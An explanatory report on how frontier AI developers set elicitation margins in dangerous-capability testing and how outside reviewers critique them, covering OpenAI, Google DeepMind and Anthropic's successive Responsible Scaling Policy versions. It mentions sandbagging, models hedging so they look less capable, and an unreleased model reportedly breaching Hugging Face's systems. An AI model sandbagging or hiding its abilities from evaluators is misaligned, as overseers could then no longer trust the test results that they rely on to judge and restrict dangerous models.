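# External scorecards and critiques of AI developers' elicitation margins

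## What an elicitation margin is and who checks it

An elicitation margin, which some developers call a safety buffer, is the gap an AI developer leaves between a model's score on a safety test and the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. Developers need this margin because tests usually reveal less than a model can do, and because users keep finding better ways to use a model after testing ends. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests under policies they wrote themselves. Several outside groups check the policies and the results.

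A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only seven of the twelve addressed elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

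### From threshold to safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises security controls and safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. The Critical threshold covers abilities that would open up a new kind of threat, such as helping an expert develop a dangerous novel pathogen. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

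Nobody can test the biological threshold directly, since that would mean giving novices a model and seeing whether they could build a weapon, so developers use indirect tests. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand that suggests the model may have reached the actual threshold. Slower studies with human experts can follow. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

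A developer usually hopes for a rule-out, a conclusion that the model does not reach the threshold. A model that fails at tasks easier than building the weapon presumably cannot help much with building it. Success at those tasks is weaker evidence that the model does reach the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, says that some tests can help to rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not mean a model has reached it. For example, a model that can answer exam questions about virology may not be able to help someone grow a virus.

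When a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can test further or act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI did some of each in 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at or above a threshold in all three areas that OpenAI tracks. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the findings from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement. For such a model, the relevant margin is the distance to the next threshold up.

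### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that succeeds in a fair test can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt, or with a different prompt or tools.

Let S(e) be the score a model gets when the tester uses elicitation method e. The score that matters for safety is the highest S(e) across all the methods a determined attacker could use. The tester has tried only some of those methods, so the best measured score is a lower bound on that maximum. The bound is not strict, because luck in a small sample or test answers that leaked into the training data can push a score too high. Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less ability than real users or attackers could. Testers have half a dozen main ways to reduce it.

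The most basic elicitation method is to remove refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines a question about pathogens scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. An attacker who gets around the refusal could still get that answer, so testers want a version of the model without the training or filters that block it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the group, which works on biological risk, several variants of the model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards.

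Prompting comes next. A model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece can draw on the text before it. If the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, the model can write down intermediate results and build on them instead of having to work everything out in one step. Recent models are trained to reason this way, so the wording of the prompt now matters less, and the setting that controls how long the model may think matters more.

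Tools and scaffolding matter most for long tasks. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. The model generates a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate the next step. A model without scaffolding can describe a cyberattack but cannot carry one out. OpenAI defines part of its Critical cybersecurity threshold in terms of a "tool-augmented model", so a test without tools would measure the wrong thing.

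Allowing repeated attempts can also raise a model's score. Under the scoring rule known as pass@n, a task counts as solved if at least one of n attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the same model scores about 65% under pass@10. With fifty attempts, it scores above 99%. To keep the pass@10 score down to 10%, the success rate on a single attempt would have to be about 1%.

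This example holds only if the attempts are independent and 10% is the model's success rate on the task in question. A model that scores 10% on a test because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine will still score 10% with ten attempts. Pass@10 also describes a real danger only where the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in succeeded, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols, nine of them wrong, may have no way to pick the right one. The fair number of attempts therefore depends on the threat, and a developer that reports only single attempts on hacking tasks is probably reporting too little.

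Fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of the task, changes the model. It can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed or strengthen latent ones. Whether an attacker can do it depends on access. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it. OpenAI gives the release of weights as its example of when tests should include fine-tuning. A thief could also fine-tune a stolen model, even if the developer never planned to release its weights.

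Last, the tester can allow a larger inference budget, which gives the model more computation while it works on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in computation, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Had AISI stopped every run at five hours, it would have recorded no successes, and the model would have looked safe on this test. AISI still described its results as showing the model's minimum capabilities.

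These techniques compound. If better scaffolding raises the success rate on a single attempt from 10% to 20%, pass@10 rises from 65% to 89%. A tester who skips several techniques can measure a success rate far below what a patient attacker would get.

All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test, and more attempts or better tools do not necessarily help against it.

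### The forms a margin can take

No tester can try every elicitation method, and some don't exist yet at the time of the test. The margin has to cover the methods that weren't tried. Developers have used or proposed several kinds of margin, which rest on different assumptions.

A compute gap expresses the margin as a multiple of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling the efficiency of a training method counts the same as doubling the computation. The developer designs its tests to give a warning while the model is still that multiple short of the danger level. Anthropic's first policy set the multiple at six. Outsiders could in principle check such a number, but ability does not rise smoothly with compute, and the gap does not directly protect against a better scaffold that someone builds around the finished model.

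With a time gap, the developer tests again every few months and tries to make sure that a model which passes today will not reach the threshold before the next test. This covers new scaffolds and prompting tricks that appear at the expected pace. If progress speeds up, the same number of months gives less protection.

With a lower trigger score, the developer acts before the test result reaches the level it associates with danger. For example, if it believes that a score of 80% on a set of hacking tasks would mark the threshold, and it starts to act at 50%, the margin is 30 percentage points. That is enough only if better elicitation would add less than 30 points. It would have been too small in the pass@10 example, where nine extra attempts added 55 points.

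A developer can also build assumptions about future tools into the test. It might give the model help that today's scaffolds cannot provide, or raise the measured score by the amount that earlier models gained from a year of better tools. This addresses the problem most directly, but it replaces a measurement with a forecast, so an outsider who wants to check the margin has to check the forecast.

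Developers do not make margins huge because a large margin restricts models that are in fact harmless, delays their release and causes them to refuse requests from legitimate biologists and security researchers. The dispute is mostly about who should bear the uncertainty while nobody knows how big the gap is.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

In the latest public version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the second, from April 2025, OpenAI commits to approximating the full capability that an adversary could extract from the model. It says it will test at the highest-capability settings, using a version of the model that very rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available at the time. To deal with sandbagging, it plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true capability. It regards any single round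 of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to account for this uncertainty in its assessments.

OpenAI does not specify how much uncertainty, or in what way. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, OpenAI (2026) goes a little further and promises to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Its one example is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. That is a real margin, and the handling of Astra in August fits it. But it applies only once OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out a crossing, and the document contains no figure that would force that conclusion. Both documents leave the final determination to a holistic judgment of the evidence. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging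 Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI plans to rewrite the older one. The report followed the Astra finding and a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by another unreleased OpenAI model.

Google DeepMind says less about method and more about timing. Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April, calls the main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To find out how close a model is to one, the company runs "early warning evaluations", which test the specific routes to harm it has identified. It also sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, to catch a model line that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This margin therefore combines a lower trigger with a time gap. In the tests, Google DeepMind will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", taking into account the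 systems that people will likely build with the model. This is a modest version of the assumption of future tooling. The framework has no counterpart to OpenAI's promise to test a version that rarely refuses.

Reports on individual models contain more detail. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation, others on elicitation for cybersecurity and manipulation, and a passage on deliberate underperformance in the biological and chemical tests.

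When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind analyses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which normally means safeguards. If it finds that the risk remains acceptable and the model's abilities are still distant from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, because developers set these thresholds on thin evidence, and a test that is too easy will raise false alarms until somebody changes it. But the company changes the threshold after seeing the result, and it also decides what "distant" means. This report calls the general problem discretionary downgrading, which means using criteria that nobody fixed in advance to judge that a result is below a threshold when it could count as reaching it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the new version better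 overall but still reliant on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Google DeepMind also argues for less caution when assessing AI research risks. For most risks, it reasons that tests need to be conservative because outsiders may work harder at drawing out a model's abilities than the company did in its assessment. For AI research, it expects no other group to put in significantly more effort than it does, so it may also rely on what it observes about its own progress. The reasoning about rival effort seems right, but it means that part of the evidence is internal information about research speed, which is about the hardest kind for an outsider to check.

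### The outside checkers and their questions

METR both tests models and reviews developers' own assessments. Apollo Research specialises in evaluating AI models for deceptive behaviour, including sandbagging. Both are among the four groups that will work inside OpenAI as embedded assessors. The arrangement, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk, based largely on what they publish. AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has scored developers on their safety practices and examined their test reports in detail.

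These groups ask three different questions about a margin: whether the promise is adequate, whether the developer kept it, and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. A developer can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might fully keep a weak promise, or break a strict one by testing a month late and still be right that the model was safe.

Adequacy is the easiest to judge from outside because the policy is public. A reader can see without access to the model that the policy gives no number for "appropriate safety margins". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the second version of the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. SaferAI's ratings also mostly address adequacy.

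It is harder to find out whether the developer kept its promise, especially if the promise is loosely worded. Someone with a company's training records can check whether it tested again after a sixfold increase in effective compute, but almost any scaffolding might satisfy a promise to apply appropriate scaffolding. The records are also internal, so outsiders learn of many lapses only when a developer admits them. A developer that breaks its own framework may now also be violating the Californian law.

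The question about evidence takes the most technical work. A reviewer has to find out how many attempts the model got, with which tools and what budget, whether it was refusing, and whether a better set-up would have raised the score above the threshold. Some of this information is in system cards and in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the risks of all its models in scope, required by its policy since February 2026. Sometimes the reviewer finds that the developer's conclusion is probably true but does not follow from the tests it published. A company may have good private reasons to think a model is safe, but a reviewer who sees only a score of 10% on single attempts cannot tell whether it does.

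## Anthropic's 2024 account of its own lapses

On October 15, 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to fully follow its Responsible Scaling Policy in four ways, all related to testing. It described these lapses, which it found in a review of the policy's first year, on the page where it still logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that they posed minimal risk. On the same day, it introduced a new version of the policy that changed several of the rules it had not followed.

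### The rules and the shortfalls

The rules date from September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of the policy. It sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale of safeguards loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3 required much stronger security and protection against misuse, and the tests had to give warning before a model needed those safeguards.

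Anthropic promised to run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It finished its latest round three days late, and said its teams had used the extra time to improve the tests by refining their elicitation. It then clarified how it measures the interval and lengthened it to six months so that teams would not have to rush.

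The three-day lapse hardly mattered. In the new policy, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after a model's initial training are worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, who quotes the estimate in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), thought it might be too high. Even at that rate, a model's effective compute grows by only about 1% in three days, compared with 32% in three months and 73% in six. The remedy therefore allowed far more untested progress than the lapse did.

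The new interval was also harder to verify. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. If it checked every two months, it might find at five and a half months that no tests were due, and not check again until seven and a half. By 2025 the company was counting six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. It therefore decided that Claude Opus 4.1 needed no new tests under the policy, though it ran some automated ones voluntarily.

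The next lapse concerned the tests of autonomy, which is a model's ability to act for long periods without human help. Version 1.0 of the policy listed five tasks: build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals access keys, write a worm that spreads a language-model agent across poorly secured machines, plant a backdoor in an open model, exploit a database flaw, and add a feature to a web framework. Anthropic called these placeholders and expected to change them. But it had promised to record any policy update in the document before putting it into effect, and it replaced the tasks without doing so. Anthropic said the policy was ambiguous about whether this needed an update, and that the new tests better captured the intended difficulty of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It resolved the ambiguity in the new policy and said it would clarify such points proactively in future.

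Anthropic had also promised to test with something close to its best elicitation techniques, because someone who stole the model could use them too. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought (step-by-step) prompting and best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best. Anthropic said it had disclosed these limitations in an internal report and believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Its remedy was to start tracking such gaps systematically.

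The last shortfall involved the elicitation margin, the sixfold buffer in effective compute. The buffer had to be more than fourfold because Anthropic could scale a model up fourfold between tests. If a model just avoided triggering a test at one sixth of the danger level, a fourfold increase would take it to four sixths of that level, leaving a spare factor of 1.5. If the test really triggered at one third of the danger level, the same increase could take the model a third above the danger level before the next test.

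In one unnamed domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It said that current techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Its only remedy was to note the problem in the new policy, which relied more on written argument than on a numerical buffer.

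### Whether the risk was minimal

Unlike the late finish, which was purely procedural, the change of tasks may have altered what the tests measured. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it judged autonomy by whether the model could write code that passed preset checks, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. The October account does not identify the model whose tests it describes. If it means tests like these, they resemble only one of the original five tasks, adding a feature. The others also required the model to break into systems, manage cloud accounts or train another model. The coding tests may still have been the better measure, as Anthropic says, but outsiders would need to see them to compare them with the original tasks.

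Weak elicitation and an unproven buffer both affect what the results mean, and each makes the other worse because the buffer has to cover whatever the elicitation misses. In the worst case described above, the spare factor is 1.5, so if the missing techniques were worth more than a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute, a model could reach the danger level without triggering a test, even with a true sixfold buffer.

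Anthropic's public announcement the same day, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the problem more mildly. It said that standard techniques might have drawn out "slightly better model performance", and that the company's tests still showed sufficient distance from the thresholds. It did not mention the missing buffer.

Anthropic's conclusion requires only that the elicitation gap be smaller than the distance to the threshold, not that the gap itself be small. Stein-Perlman accepted that better elicitation probably would not have pushed the models over a threshold, but he did not believe that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Anthropic itself had written in its May 2024 report on tests of Claude 3 Opus that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". In a reply to Stein-Perlman, a member of the company's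 Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in its evaluations, conceded "significant under-elicitation" and defended only the claim that the models were far from the threshold.

In the Claude 3 Opus report, Anthropic's staff had also estimated about a 30% chance that three more months of work on elicitation, with no additional pretraining, would take the model past the warning level for autonomy. They gave the same odds for at least one of the warning levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cybersecurity. The warning levels were lower than the thresholds themselves, so crossing one would not have shown that the model was dangerous. Still, a 30% chance does not suggest that better elicitation would make only a slight difference.

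Stein-Perlman had credited Anthropic with using chain-of-thought prompting in a comparison of developers' testing that accompanied his *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024). Anthropic had never explicitly claimed this in writing, and he had inferred it from the company's documents and from conversations with its staff. After the disclosure, he also complained that some tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting and that Anthropic's belief in a small elicitation gap was "in tension with previous statements".

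Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published that same month, gives some evidence of how much basic techniques can raise scores on ordinary benchmarks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, a better prompt and a limit of 50 steps instead of 15 raised the model's score from 14.9% to 22%, though the margins of error overlap slightly. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, taking the most common of 64 answers raised it from 16.0% to 27.6%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, step-by-step reasoning added less than two points. The gap may therefore have been small if the weak tests were mostly knowledge questions, and large if they required long chains of action or calculation.

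The same figures suggest that a developer cannot assume the gap is constant across models. On AIME, voting over 64 answers added about 4 points for Claude 3 Opus, 7 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly 12 for the upgraded one. It lowered the score of the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet. Stein-Perlman gives a more extreme example from cybersecurity. Meta published the CyberSecEval 2 tests without doing any elicitation, and Google's Project Naptime then used basic techniques to raise the score on one class of tests from 5% to 100%.

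Anthropic could have supported its claim most directly by rerunning the weak tests with the missing techniques and publishing both sets of scores next to the thresholds. It could also have run its model with the best openly available scaffolding, as Stein-Perlman recommends, and shown that its own scaffolding did at least as well. Reading the transcripts of failed attempts would have helped separate real inability from easily fixed mistakes. In the June 2024 addendum, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had stayed below its preset levels in all the dangerous areas, but gave neither the scores nor the levels. It also acknowledged that safety training might have made the model hedge its answers and look less capable than it was. The conclusion that the risk was minimal is still plausible, since even Anthropic's main critic on this point shared it, but outsiders could not check how far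 the model was from the threshold.

### The replication threshold

Stein-Perlman had also accused Anthropic of turning a binding threshold into a mere warning without amending its policy, a more serious charge that he later retracted. The main text of version 1.0 treated a model as ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks in the appendix. The pass@10 rule applied to each task. But the Claude 3 Opus report called this score a "yellow line", Anthropic's name for a warning level below the real threshold, or "red line". Stein-Perlman allowed that the original threshold might have been too low, but thought that in that case Anthropic should raise it officially. He did not claim that any model had crossed it.

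The employee from the stress-testing team answered that "yellow line" was the internal term for the score past which Anthropic could no longer rule out the dangerous capability. Another commenter found that the policy's appendix did not match its main text. In the appendix, Anthropic described the five tasks as examples and placeholders, and the 50% figure as a conservative choice that implemented the safety buffer. On this reading, the real threshold was a 50% success rate across all tasks of that kind, of which the five were only a sample. Stein-Perlman apologised with a "mea culpa" and corrected the charge wherever he had made it publicly. In his correction, he wrote that the policy was ambiguous and had not really committed Anthropic to what he had thought.

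He was probably right to withdraw it. Version 1.0 also allowed Anthropic to decide, after a test had triggered, that the test was too conservative. Even then, the company had to pause training, analyse the risk and update the policy before continuing, so a warning line was a real constraint under these rules.

The commenter who defended Anthropic on the wording still thought the test was a poor warning line. A model had to pass three of the five tasks to reach 50%. If a model could pass 60% of all such tasks, and the five were a random sample, it would pass two or fewer about 32% of the time, and the test would miss that it was already over the threshold. The commenter suggested that Anthropic may have hoped ten tries per task would make up for this.

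The ambiguity also left Anthropic room to downgrade a result at its discretion. The 50% figure either defined the danger level, with no buffer below it, or was itself the buffer, in which case the policy contained no measurable definition of the danger level. If a model had scored 60%, Anthropic could have chosen between these readings after seeing the result. Its plan for Claude 3.5 Sonnet already involved more discretion than version 1.0 did. If the model had exceeded a preset level, a council of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy), the leads of its evaluations and outside experts would have decided whether the model needed further tests or stronger protections. Testing the model was voluntary, however, because it had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute that required the full procedure.

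### Compliance checks since 2024

A company that reviews itself also decides what counts as a lapse. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-2 security measures after RAND, a research organisation, published its report on protecting model weights. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post noted that the report came out in late May 2024 and that Anthropic never published the list. Anthropic had not set a deadline, but it did not mention the promise in its October account.

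Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, now requires the company to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review is to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer would easily have caught the late tests in 2024, and probably the unrecorded change of tasks. The weak elicitation would have been harder to catch, because deciding whether a test was close to Anthropic's best requires technical judgment.

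Anthropic does not promise to publish this review, and none appears to be public. Its log of policy changes, which runs to May 26, 2026, has no mention of one. The company also promises regular internal reviews.

The policy leaves questions of substance to outside reviewers of the Risk Reports. Anthropic must obtain such a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. Such reviewers can find errors that a procedural check would miss. For example, METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its description of a staff survey.

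Employees can report suspected breaches as well. Anthropic updated its noncompliance reporting policy internally in February 2026 and published it on March 24. The update added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Under version 3.4, staff can report anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect whistleblowers from retaliation and update its board every quarter. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional. AIWI, an AI whistleblowing group, noted in its analysis that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that were not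 yet public.

Anthropic has since admitted another weakness in its elicitation, this time as a caveat on one result rather than a breach of its rules. In 2026 the company tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* (2026), Anthropic found that the model was under-elicited enough to undermine the company's confidence in the result, and had no alternative test.

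That February, Anthropic also wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if it judged the model below the threshold.

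## Anthropic's move from a numerical buffer to written argument

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 1.0, the elicitation margin was a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 replaced the buffer with a written argument that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. Since version 3.0, the policy has had no specific rule about margins or elicitation, and Anthropic instead makes a written argument about the overall risk from its models. Critics think this leaves the company too free to explain away a worrying test result. Its defenders reply that nobody could measure the old buffer.

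### How the sixfold buffer worked on paper

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. This sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests, so that training could continue while staff ran them.

To build such a test, Anthropic had to know what score a model would get at one sixth of the danger level. It had no dangerous model to measure, so it had to extrapolate from weaker ones. Suppose a score of 80% marks the danger level and the test triggers at 50%. If each doubling of effective compute adds 10 points, the model is three doublings away from danger when the test triggers, which is an eightfold buffer. If each doubling adds 20 points, the model is one and a half doublings away, and the buffer is only about 2.8-fold, which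 is less than the growth Anthropic allowed between two tests.

Real scores don't rise in straight lines, and some abilities appear suddenly. The 80% mark is also a guess. When Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, it said the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict the buffer's precise size with confidence. It admitted the same day that its tests in one domain had not been built to establish the buffer.

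Under a separate elicitation rule in version 1.0, a model counted as dangerous if it could do the dangerous thing immediately, or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be less than $1 million of fine-tuning, scaffolding and other improvements. Anthropic noted that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's safety training within that limit, so a model's refusals were likely irrelevant to its classification.

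The rules for the autonomy tests were more detailed. Each attempt at a task had a budget of roughly $1,000, about the cost of eight hours of a human expert's time. Anthropic was to raise this budget to account for any known elicitation improvements it had not yet implemented, which provided a small margin for future tools. A person also had to read the transcripts and work out why the model had failed, in case the scaffolding was the cause.

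Anthropic also planned to stop deploying a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if it found after release that it had under-elicited the model and that the model could pass the tests. It expected to be stricter at higher safety levels, where it might test after every twofold increase or use a more conservative buffer.

### The argument that replaced the number

In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. It now had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". By "widely accessible" it meant techniques available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic said it included headroom because someone might steal the model after the tests or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning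 products, but it said these effects were very difficult to estimate.

This margin covers only the improvements Anthropic expects. Its size therefore depends on which improvements the company would find surprising, and two careful people could disagree widely about that.

Version 2.0 also changed the standard for elicitation from Anthropic's own best techniques to what a realistic attacker could do. Anthropic's researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model with resources that could stand in for such an attacker's. The new text is more concrete in places. Anthropic promised to test versions of the model without safety training, and at minimum to fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. But a frontier developer's best techniques are probably better than most attackers', so the old standard was more demanding if Anthropic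 followed it.

Anthropic also had to forecast informally whether further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round of tests. If it could not make the case that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

The old sixfold buffer would not have covered the longer test interval of six months in the worst case, in which training adds just under a fourfold increase. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after initial training add a threefold gain per year, which is a factor of 1.32 over three months and 1.73 over six. Combined with the increase from training, the total is 5.3 over three months, which is within the buffer, and 6.9 over six months, which is outside it. The buffer would have held over six months only if these improvements added less than about a 2.25-fold gain per year. Anthropic dropped the buffer when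 it lengthened the interval, so the conflict never arose.

One small part of the buffer remained. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could choose whether to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic kept the same wording on elicitation, forecasts and intervals. Two months earlier, in version 2.1, it had dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

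Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite that included no standard for elicitation, no forecasts of future scores and no requirement to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, to analyse any public model significantly more capable than those in the last report, and to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk. For each threshold, it recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that their models would not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it could not yet give much detail in advance about which tests would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. It also conceded that developers might have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

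The burden of proof also moved back, at least for automated AI research. Under version 2.2, a model counted as past that threshold unless Anthropic could show otherwise. Under version 3.0, it counts if Anthropic determines that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 still requires a positive determination, but part of the test is cautious, because if the pace of AI progress doubles, Anthropic needs only to find it plausible that automation was a substantial cause.

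Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. In 2024, Anthropic had called the missing buffer a minimal risk on the grounds that abilities were improving fairly smoothly.

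| Version | Elicitation | Margin | Timing | Final determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Close to Anthropic's best techniques, including further work costing up to 1% of training | Sixfold in effective compute | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | The test score triggers a response; the board approves any change of tests |
| 2.0 (October 2024) and 2.2 (May 2025) | What a realistic attacker could do, on models without safety training | No crossing without "surprising advances", plus informal forecasts | A fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
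| 3.0 (February 2026) | No specific rule | No specific rule | Risk Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | No specific rule | No specific rule | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, but the trust can request an outside review |

### Who makes the final determination

Version 1.0 did not name anyone to make the final decision on whether a model was below a threshold. A score above the trigger was enough to start the company's response. If Anthropic overruled a test as overly conservative, the board had to approve the resulting policy update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy defined "overly conservative" in advance as a buffer greater than sixfold. Anthropic later said it could not measure such a buffer with confidence, so in practice somebody would have had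 to use judgment.

In version 2.0, Anthropic gave the "ultimate determination" to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share their decision, the evidence and any feedback with the board and the trust before deployment. The board no longer approved the tests; Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The same two executives also resolved any unintentional ambiguities in the policy.

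They kept the final determination in version 3.0, but now they inform the board and the trust promptly after approving a Risk Report. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

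None of these arrangements gives an outsider a veto. A reviewer can publicly disagree with the company, which may embarrass it, but the chief executive can still go ahead.

### The charge that the wording became too vague

In October 2024, SaferAI cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in response to version 2.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. It objected mainly to the move from precisely defined thresholds and safeguards to qualitative descriptions. SaferAI was grading the written policy, so the lower grade did not show that Anthropic had misjudged any model.

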